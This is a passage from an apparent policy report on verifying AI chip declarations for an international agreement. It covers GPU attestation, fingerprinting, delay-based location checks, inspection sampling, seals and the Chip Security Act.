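A security product's threat model states which attackers it should resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such physical attacks are outside Intel's threat model, and AMD (2025) takes the same view and plans no mitigation. After an earlier attack, Intel recommended keeping servers in secure physical environments and using cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025).

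Intel's recommendation is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building and would lose customers if it let people tamper with the machines. In a compute declaration, the declarant owns the building and employs the guards, and is also the party the verifier suspects of cheating. A state could give its engineers months alone with the hardware. The recommendation would protect the verifier only if someone other than the declarant controlled access to the machines, for example through inspectors' seals and cameras.

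The danger is smaller if the verifier checks the GPU's signature itself instead of accepting a result from software on the declarant's server. The verifier then relies less on the server processor, and to forge that signature the declarant would have to obtain the identity or attestation key inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues say that sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU are technically challenging and very likely to damage the chip permanently. But they too treat these attacks as out of scope, so their study is not evidence that a well-funded state would fail.

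With a copied key, an ordinary computer could sign as if it were the chip. A declarant with an undeclared site doesn't need the copy if it can relay the verifier's challenge to the original chip. The copy becomes useful when the verifier also times the answer to judge how far away the chip is, because a computer beside the replica could sign quickly while the original worked hundreds of kilometres away. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovered the theft, and signatures made with the stolen key would look normal.

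Even so, the declarant could not use copied keys to list chips that never existed, because each key belongs to a chip that Nvidia made and certified. To invent a chip, the declarant would need one of the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates.

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as an open question whether protected hardware could robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip. Nvidia's recent chips now appear able to do this against an attacker on the network, apart from relaying, but it is still unclear whether they can do it against an owner with a laboratory. The verifier also has to trust whoever issued the keys. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that hardware attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer but doesn't remove the need for it. Even a verifier that does every calculation itself relies on Nvidia for the reference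 values and certificate status, which is awkward for a state that distrusts American suppliers.

### What confidential computing costs

Nvidia developed GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data moving to and from the chip so that the operator of the machine cannot read it. If attesting a chip meant running it in this mode permanently, declarants would lose computing power.

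Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the loss on a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. They ran the same work with the mode on and off, on the same hardware:

| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with software patches | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
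| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with poorly configured software | 30–40% |

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they report the unflattering ones as well.

Most of the loss comes from communication, because the GPU calculates as fast as before. Each time the server's main processor submits an operation, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 operations per step, submitting them one by one made a step take 2.4 times as long as without the mode. Bundling them into a single submission cut the slowdown to about 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and the mode encrypts that traffic too.

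For a declarant that used all 100,000 chips for training, a loss of 10–13% would be like switching off 10,000 to 13,000 of them. The loss might be larger, because the largest training runs span many servers and Asad and Grunseid measured only one. They expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently. They also did not measure how long attestation takes.

An identity check on recent chips does not require confidential computing mode. The documentation for Nvidia's attestation software lists general GPU attestation separately from attestation for confidential computing, and only the second requires a protected virtual machine. Fleet Intelligence runs its checks on systems with the mode switched off, according to Nvidia's *DEB Installation*. A declarant with Blackwell chips could therefore answer identity challenges without the losses in the table. It would need confidential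 computing only if the agreement also required protected evidence about what the chips were running.

Hopper chips are less convenient to check because Fleet Intelligence monitors them but does not attest them, so their owners might have to use confidential mode during the check. Gu and colleagues report that a change of mode takes effect when the GPU resets, so a declarant could restart a chosen H100 in confidential mode, answer the challenge, and then restart it out of that mode. This would briefly interrupt each chip the verifier picked but cause no lasting loss of speed.

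## Can a verifier tell which chip is answering, and from where?

Even with attestation, a declarant can pass off a replica in two ways. They can forward the verifier's challenge to the original chip at another site, or sign with a key copied from that chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest that someone with ion beams or laser microscopes could extract keys from Nvidia's chips.

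A verifier may be able to detect forwarding by timing the answer, because no signal travels faster than light and forwarding therefore takes time. Timing doesn't help against a copied key, so the verifier would have to recognise the chip by something its owner cannot copy.

### Hardware fingerprints

Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two chips of the same model, which affect how fast signals move through each chip. A hardware fingerprint is a measurement of those differences. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose response to a challenge depends on such differences, and nobody, including the manufacturer, can build a second circuit that responds in the same way. Tee and Happel look for this behaviour in ordinary GPUs using only software, so manufacturers would not have to change the chips.

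Before the manufacturer sells the chips, someone the verifier trusts enrols them by running a fingerprinting program on every chip with many random inputs, called seeds, and recording the resulting fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends a chip one of its seeds. The chip runs the program again, and the verifier compares the new fingerprint with the enrolled ones for that seed. The verifier must keep each seed secret until it is needed and use it only once, for the same reason that it uses fresh nonces.

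Challenging a chip every day for five years would use about 1,825 seeds. Tee and Happel's program takes 2.9 seconds per run, and they enrolled each seed with eight runs. At that rate, enrolment would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours. Chips already in use have not been enrolled. Inspectors could enrol them on a first visit, but a later match would show only that the chip is the one they saw that day.

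Fingerprints are harder to use in a committed record than keys. Two measurements of the same chip differ slightly, and any difference produces a completely different hash, so the verifier cannot check a new fingerprint by comparing its hash with a committed one. Instead, the verifier would have to keep the enrolment data and use the device identifier in an opened record to look up the right chip.

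The verifier must also decide how close a match has to be. If *f* is the enrolled fingerprint, *g* the new one and *T* the threshold, it accepts the chip when

$$\sum_j |f_j-g_j|\le T.$$

A low threshold causes more false rejections, in which the right chip fails, while a high threshold causes more false acceptances, in which a different chip passes. With a false rejection rate of 1%, a check of all 100,000 declared chips would wrongly flag about 1,000. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, about 20 of the 2,000 replicas at Site 2 would pass if the declarant answered for them with other GPUs.

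### Tests on real GPUs

Tee and Happel's program fingerprints a GPU by recording, over many rounds, the order in which its processors increase a shared counter. A GPU contains many small processors (132 in Nvidia's H200), and the value each one reads from the counter shows its place in the order. This order varies from chip to chip. The seed determines which thread on each processor takes part in a round and how long it waits before starting, so each seed gives a different fingerprint.

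Researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. The closest enrolled fingerprint came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, the match was correct every time.

That score measures how often the right chip was the best match among 24. A verifier checking a declaration already knows which chip should be answering, so it needs the two error rates, which measure how often it would wrongly pass or fail a chip. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. Tee and Happel say distinguishing more chips would probably take more runs at both enrolment and verification.

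*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a different test, for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether the provider has swapped it. The test times how long each of the GPU's processors takes to read from different regions of memory and uses the resulting map of delays as a fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, fully loaded for six hours and measured the map about once a minute. The delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first.

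They then used the maps to tell the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and classified every processor's pattern correctly. But the two cards are different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that such methods can separate chips of the same model, which checking a declaration of 100,000 similar chips would require.

| | Tee and Happel | Alpay and Alpay |
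|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 24 of one model | Five, each of a different model |
| Identification | 98.8% with one run, 100% with two | 100% between two chips of different models |
| Longest stability test | Ten runs per seed | Six hours at full load |
| New answer for each challenge | Yes | No |
| Controlled range of temperatures | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ageing | Not tested | Not tested |
| Firmware updates | Not tested | Not tested |

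The untested conditions matter because a treaty might run for a decade. The RTX 5090 ran for six hours at a median temperature of 62°C, which gives little evidence of how a chip's fingerprint will behave after a move to a colder hall or five years of use. If fingerprints drift, genuine chips will start to fail the check, and the verifier will have to loosen the threshold or enrol them again. Tee and Happel suggest modelling the drift or enrolling each chip under a range of conditions.

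Alpay and Alpay's method may be more useful for checking a chip's model. Their program found no division in the memory system of a V100, an older Nvidia chip. On an H200 it found two groups of 66 processors, and on a B200 two groups of 74, with a delay of about 30 cycles for reads that crossed between the halves. Inspectors could use this to catch a declarant that listed a B200 as an older model that has no key. They would have to run the program themselves, because a declarant that ran it for them could send results recorded on a real V100.

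### Timing the answer

A delay-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a landmark, a trusted server at a known position. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if the answer takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* is limited by

$$d\le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10 ms round trip, a signal can travel at most 2,000 km through fibre, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. In a vacuum light covers 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A cautious verifier should use the higher figure, because a state could build microwave links, which carry signals through air at almost the vacuum speed.

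With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the area where all the circles overlap. A declarant can delay its answers, which makes the circles larger and the chip seem farther away, but it cannot make a distant chip seem close as long as the answer depends on the challenge.

Ordinary pings, which request a reply from another computer, do not meet that condition because the reply is often predictable. A dishonest computer can therefore send it before the request arrives, which a signed nonce would prevent. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attacks that shorten apparent delays by manipulating pings and a related tool, traceroute. By combining shorter and longer delays, an attacker can fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place.

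In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that a software-only version of delay-based checks looks feasible and relatively cheap. It also finds delay-based checks harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. Alpay and Alpay first measured delays between 30 landmarks and a rented machine advertised as in Sofia. The tightest limit put the machine within 3,168 km of one landmark, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For a B200, they collected measurements from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network. They discarded one device that reported a physically impossible delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The others placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device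 measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km in fibre, or 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. A V100 with no landmark that close was placed within 270 km of its declared site.

These tests used traceroute rather than signed nonces, so they show how accurate the method is when nobody interferes.

### Why a region is not a rack

The example record in the 100,000-chip declaration places a chip at Site 2, hall 3, rack 118, slot 6. Light in fibre can travel 100 metres and back in one microsecond, so every microsecond of unexplained delay adds 100 metres to the possible distance. To show that a chip was within one metre of a point, the verifier would have to account for the delay to within 10 nanoseconds, or about 20 B200 clock cycles, and the chip needs far longer than that to compute a signature.

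A landmark inside the data centre would remove most of the signal's travel time but not the chip's processing time. If a chip there took 1 ms to return a signed answer, the verifier could conclude only that it was within 100 km of the landmark by fibre. The verifier could subtract the usual processing time to get a tighter limit, but a declarant that found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip beyond that limit.

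How well this works against replicas depends on where the originals are. Suppose the verifier has a landmark 50 km from Site 2, and genuine chips there answer in 2 ms. If the undeclared fifth site is 400 km from Site 2, forwarding a challenge there and back adds 4 ms in fibre, or about 2.7 ms by microwave. The verifier would notice that the replicas' answers took more than twice as long as the others. If the fifth site is only 20 km away, forwarding adds 0.2 ms, which the declarant could blame on a busy network. A declarant that expected delay checks would therefore hide its chips near a declared site.

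A slow answer may be due to network congestion rather than cheating, so the verifier should repeat the challenge with new nonces and use the fastest answer. If none is fast enough, the verifier has not confirmed the chip's location, and the agreement should specify what happens next, such as a visit by inspectors.

### Combining a fingerprint with a delay

Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint stops a declarant from forwarding challenges, because a nearby machine that answers for the enrolled chip cannot reproduce that chip's map. This holds only if the same machine must provide both the fast answer and the fingerprint. In their tests, the network devices timed a connection to an open port on the host, while a separate program measured the GPU. Alpay and Alpay hashed the two results together, but the hash does not show that both came from the same machine. A declarant could leave a small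 computer at Site 2 to answer the timing probes while the original chip produced the fingerprint at the fifth site. The declarant could also send a saved copy of the map, since the method doesn't use a new seed each time.

Tee and Happel avoid this by timing the fingerprint itself. The verifier sends a seed and measures how long the right fingerprint takes to come back, so a nearby computer with a copied key does not help the declarant. But light could travel 290,000 km and back through fibre in the 2.9 seconds that their program takes, so the verifier has to subtract the expected running time to learn anything about the chip's location. A declarant that made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to move the chip another 2,900 km away. Tee and Happel recognise the problem and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to gain time.

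A usable version would need a much shorter program. If the program took 1 ms and the declarant could speed it up by no more than 10%, the chip could be only 10 km farther away than declared. A shorter program would presumably give a noisier fingerprint, and nobody has yet shown that one so short can identify a chip.

The declarant must also be unable to simulate the chip. Tee and Happel have not shown that their program meets this requirement, and they expect that finding out will take several rounds of attempted attacks. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a declarant that could imitate the known ones would still risk failing the next challenge. That might deter cheating, but enrolment would then have to include the reserve programs without revealing them to the declarant.

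For now, a verifier can use delays to put an upper bound on how far a challenge has travelled, but only if it trusts the chip's key, because fingerprints cannot yet replace that trust.

### The Georgetown assessment

Most work on locating chips concerns smuggling rather than treaties. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses whether each method of locating exported chips is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in September 2026.

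Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which included GPS, delay-based checks and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The Super Micro allegations, which include photos and videos of staged servers, illustrate the weakness of video inspections.

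To compare costs, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of location checks as feasible but non-trivial.

Its recommended design is a central system of delay-based checks, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would let companies choose their own methods for a trial period, then decide whether to mandate one. A single body would track where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

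CSET supports location checks with reservations. It expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra costs would deter. Leads are useful only if someone pursues them, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

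The findings carry over only partly to a compute declaration. An export regulator mainly needs to know whether a chip has left its permitted country or region, and locating it to within a few hundred kilometres is often enough. A treaty verifier needs to know whether the chip is at its declared site, which is harder to establish if the declarant has put a second site nearby. A state also has more resources than smugglers do, and could build its own communication links and spend years attacking keys. The cost comparison is also a poor guide, because it measures diverted chips found per dollar, while an inspector at a declared site can also check individual racks. Finally, a central body that knew where every chip should be would hold the information that a committed declaration hides.

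### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks of this general kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

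A House committee's version from March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more choice. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department must require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of the law taking effect. Delay-based checks and periodic on-site audits are two of several options. The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which would seem to rule out fingerprints for now.

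The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support. The R Street Institute, another think tank, objects in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that moving the Act through the defence bill has inhibited debate about it.

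According to Faisal, the current bill would let the department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because CSET found that inventory management tools were not secure enough.

The chip industry has questioned whether the Act's requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, says that Nvidia told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to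 confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is fairly weak evidence by itself.

The two accounts may also concern different standards. Using public equipment, Alpay and Alpay located a rented B200 to within 44 km, so it is possible to estimate the location of a cooperative customer's chip. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a check that withstands an owner with a laboratory, so that standard can fairly be called "untested". *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, raises the separate objection that a GPU in Singapore might serve a US company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not reveal which.

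On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

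## How many chips must inspectors check, and what can they establish?

An inspector can walk to a declared position, such as hall 3, rack 118, slot 6, and see whether a chip is there, which no remote check can yet establish. Visiting all 100,000 declared positions would take a long time, but a random sample of a few hundred is usually enough to catch a declarant that has falsified a few per cent of its records. Inspectors also need the right to visit places the declaration does not mention, so that they can find chips it leaves out.

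### The arithmetic of random checks

If a share *f* of the records is false, a single random check finds a true record with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* checks all find true records is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the inspectors find at least one false record with probability

$$P\approx 1-(1-f)^n.$$

In the falsified declaration, 2,000 of the 100,000 records lead to replicas, so *f* is 2%. One check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding a replica, but 149 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Smaller frauds take more checks:

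| False records in 100,000 | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (2%) | 114 | 149 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 230 | 299 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed because it assumes inspectors might draw the same record twice. If they never repeat a record, the last figure falls from 2,995 to about 2,950. The length of the list hardly matters if the share of false records stays the same. A list of a million chips with 2% of its records false would also take 149 checks.

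A clean result does not show that every record is true. A declarant with only 100 replicas would pass 149 checks 86% of the time. If it kept the same replicas for a year and inspectors drew a fresh sample of 149 every month, its chance of passing all 12 rounds would fall to 17%.

The verifier therefore has to decide how many false records would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets such thresholds for uranium and plutonium. It calls the amount needed for one weapon a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to yield a significant quantity. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control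 Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the agency aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

Baker applies the same reasoning to AI chips and assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and 10,000 have false records, inspectors would need about 4,650 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Chips have become more powerful since 2023, so an agreement would probably need a lower threshold, and therefore more checks.

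The verifier should also expect a cheating declarant to gain as much computing power as it can from each false record. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models an operator that falsifies as few items as possible by taking all the material from each. A declarant could similarly remove its most powerful chips first, so inspectors should check powerful chips at a higher rate.

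One false record justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud, because repairs alone will put some records out of date. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a declarant with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If it updated its declaration only once a year, a sample of 149 chips taken just before the update would include at least one replaced chip about half the time. With weekly updates, the chance would be about 1%, low enough for inspectors to investigate every mismatch.

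### Drawing the sample

As with remote challenges, the declarant must publish its root before anyone draws the sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the same order for checking what chips have been running, with the data centre committing to its records before the verifier samples them at random.

Neither side should control the selection of chips to inspect. A declarant would steer it away from the replicas, while a verifier could pick the racks that interested its intelligence service and claim the choice was random. Philippe and colleagues faced this problem in their proposal for North Korea. They thought the country might prefer to choose the order in which it revealed its nuclear sites, perhaps starting with those already known, but that random selection would give the United States more confidence.

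The two sides can use commitments to draw the sample jointly:

1. Each side secretly picks a long random number and publishes its hash.
2. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
3. They join the two numbers, and a public procedure turns the result into a list of places in the Merkle tree.

Each side fixes its number before seeing the other's, so the draw is random as long as one of them picks at random. The side that reveals its number last can work out the sample before the other side does, and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. The agreement should therefore count a declarant's refusal as a failed inspection. The tree contains 31,072 dummy records, so the two sides would need to draw about 195 places to get 149 chips.

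Inspectors should be at the declared sites, watching the exits, before the two sides reveal their numbers for the draw. On average, about three of the 149 chosen positions would contain replicas. With a day's warning, the declarant could replace these with originals from the undeclared fifth site and pass.

Inspectors also need to cover all four sites. All the replicas are at Site 2, so a team that visited only one site, chosen at random, would have at most a one in four chance of catching the declarant, however many racks it checked.

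### What a check must include

Counting boxes or reading labels would not expose replicas like those in the Super Micro allegations. A full check has five steps:

| Step | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Open the record and check it against the root | A record written after the draw |
| Go to the rack position | An empty slot |
| Disconnect the server from its networks and switch it on | A non-working replica |
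| Send the chip a nonce and check the signed answer | A working chip other than the declared one |
| Run a timed computing task | A weak processor with a copied key |

Disconnecting the server stops the declarant from forwarding the nonce through its network, but the declarant might still hide a radio in the server. Inspectors can counter this by supplying a large amount of random data for the computing task and timing the result. A hidden 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 80 seconds just to send 10 gigabytes.

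The inspectors can check the result on a laptop. If the chip multiplies two large matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*, they pick a random vector *x* and test whether

$$A(Bx)=Cx,$$

with some allowance for rounding. This shortcut, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes several thousand times fewer operations than the full multiplication when the matrices have 20,000 rows and columns. A substantially wrong answer will almost certainly fail after a few repetitions.

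The computing task can show that a chip is at least as fast as its record says, but it cannot rule out that the chip is faster, because the declarant can slow it down. Inspectors would have to rely on the model named in the attestation or on the chip's physical features to catch a powerful chip listed as a weaker model.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure for inspecting exported chips. Before the visit, the owner supplies a rack map, a list of serial numbers, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check the staff's credentials on arrival, because the Super Micro indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald consider attestation of a powered-on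 chip a stronger confirmation, though it takes more time and resources.

These checks would take up little of the declarant's computing time. Baker cautiously assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Even then, a declarant with 100,000 chips would lose only 0.04% of its annual capacity to a round of 149 checks.

The verifier can also combine quick checks of many chips with thorough checks of a few. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors take rough measurements of many containers to find large diversions, and sensitive measurements of a random sample to find small ones. For AI chips, the verifier could challenge thousands remotely and send inspectors to a few hundred.

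### Chips that move between visits

An inspection shows where chips are on the day of the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The declarant can take advantage of the gaps between inspections.

The simplest trick is to show inspectors the same chips twice, which works with older chips that have no attestation key. The declarant could show 10,000 of them at Site 4 on Monday, drive them to Site 3 overnight, change the labels and show them again on Wednesday, so the inspectors would count 20,000. A chip with a key cannot pass for two different chips, but the declarant could bring it back from the fifth site for an inspection and return it afterwards.

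A simultaneous freeze prevents double counting. At an agreed time, the declarant stops moving chips at every site, and inspectors guard the exits until they have finished. There is a precedent in START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Baker notes that in some START I inspections, inspectors could patrol the perimeter and search departing vehicles. Philippe and colleagues propose that North Korea agree not to move weapons between sites while satellites watch for movements. Satellites would be less useful for chips, because 2,000 chips would fit in 250 eight-chip servers, perhaps a few lorry loads.

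Inspectors would have to watch individual rooms as well. Baker describes how a data centre could hide undeclared chips during a visit by moving them from rooms the inspectors had not yet checked into rooms they had already checked. He also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise, a site could always say it had just shipped out the chip inspectors wanted to see.

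Tags and seals let inspectors rely on the results of one visit at the next. Inspectors attach a tag to an item to identify it, and nobody can copy or transfer the tag without leaving traces. A tag would give a keyless chip an identity that the declarant could not fake by changing a label. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, in this case a server. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors do not have to check the contents again. Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020. Sealing every eight-chip server in the 100,000-chip declaration would take 12,500 seals.

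Seals suit stored chips better than chips in use. If technicians replaced 450 chips a year, they would have to break about nine seals a week, and more for other repairs. An inspector or a camera would have to observe each repair, or the declarant could use repairs as cover for removing chips.

Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras and perimeter controls if routine visits would be too rare to catch chips being moved. Cameras need protection from tampering, and AI can now generate convincing false footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera within view of another and giving it a key that proves which device recorded the footage. They also mention a nuclear verification system that adds laser scanners, so a declarant would have to fake two kinds of evidence at once.

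The most intrusive option is to have inspectors live on site. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Baker reports that a later treaty, New START, dropped this kind of monitoring because it was expensive and not very useful. Monitoring chips this way might be harder, since a person can carry a chip out in a bag, while a missile needs a large vehicle. But smuggling out thousands of chips in bags would take many trips, and bag searches could make it very risky.

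*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site checks. As a domestic precedent, it cites the rule that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

### Quotas and notice

Arms control treaties limit how often inspectors can visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and Baker gives a range of 10 to 28 for similar treaties. With 18 visits, a verifier could inspect each of the four declared sites four times a year and use the other two for suspicious sites elsewhere. The same quota would be far too small for a state with hundreds of data centres.

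The IAEA works on a larger scale. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. He roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than the IAEA's or broadly similar. His estimate assumes 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, so it may be too low now that AI has grown rapidly.

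Lack of authority is an obstacle as well as cost. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers an AI version of the itemised inventories that nuclear facilities submit to the IAEA. Data centres would confidentially report all their hardware, including chips, servers and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea's current feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such reports. A cryptographic commitment might make states more willing to submit an inventory, but it would not give anyone the authority to inspect their data centres.

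Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking chips without travelling to them. The verifier would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This works well against smuggling, because an owner that had sent its chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. It is less useful for checking a compute declaration, because the declarant could send a chip from the fifth site as easily as from Site 2. The test would show that the declarant still had the chip, but not where it had kept it.

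### Chips that are not on the list

Checking every declared chip would not reveal the undeclared ones. If inspectors examined all 100,000 positions, they would find 98,000 working chips and 2,000 replicas, but none of the 30,000 chips without records. A declarant that used no replicas could pass a check of its entire list while holding 10,000 more chips than the cap allows.

Inspectors can find unlisted chips at declared sites by picking chips in the server room and asking the declarant to open each chip's record. If Site 2 held 5,000 unlisted chips among 30,000 listed ones, a random sample of 20 would have a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted chip. Inspectors could also search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and compare the building with its floor plan to look for hidden rooms. The IAEA checks the layout of nuclear facilities for the same reason.

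None of this helps with a fifth site that the inspectors do not know about. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, which came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s using secret facilities while the agency concentrated on declared ones. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it, generally with at least 24 hours' notice. A state that says it cannot provide access to a particular place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at adjacent locations or in some other way.

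Visits to places that the verifier names because it suspects a violation are often called challenge inspections. To request one, the verifier needs some idea of where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's routine procedures were the main source of information.

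### A provable answer for every place

Philippe and colleagues designed a Merkle tree that would force North Korea to give a provable answer about any suspected site. They laid a grid over a map of the country, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. The rectangle spans 6 degrees of latitude and 7 of longitude, so the grid has

$$(7\times 60)\times(6\times 60)=151{,}200$$

points. Neighbouring points are about 1.85 km apart from north to south and 1.4 km from east to west.

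Every point has its own leaf in the tree. North Korea would record each nuclear or missile site in the leaf for its location and mark every other leaf as having nothing to declare. It would probably have only 100 to 200 sites, so almost all the leaves would have nothing to declare. Each leaf also includes a salt and a number supplied by the United States, to prove that North Korea did not prepare the commitment before receiving that number.

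A place's coordinates determine the position of its leaf in the tree. North Korea writes the two grid numbers in binary and joins them into an 18-digit string, and each digit determines whether to go left or right at the next branch. North Korea therefore cannot answer a question about one place by opening the leaf for another.

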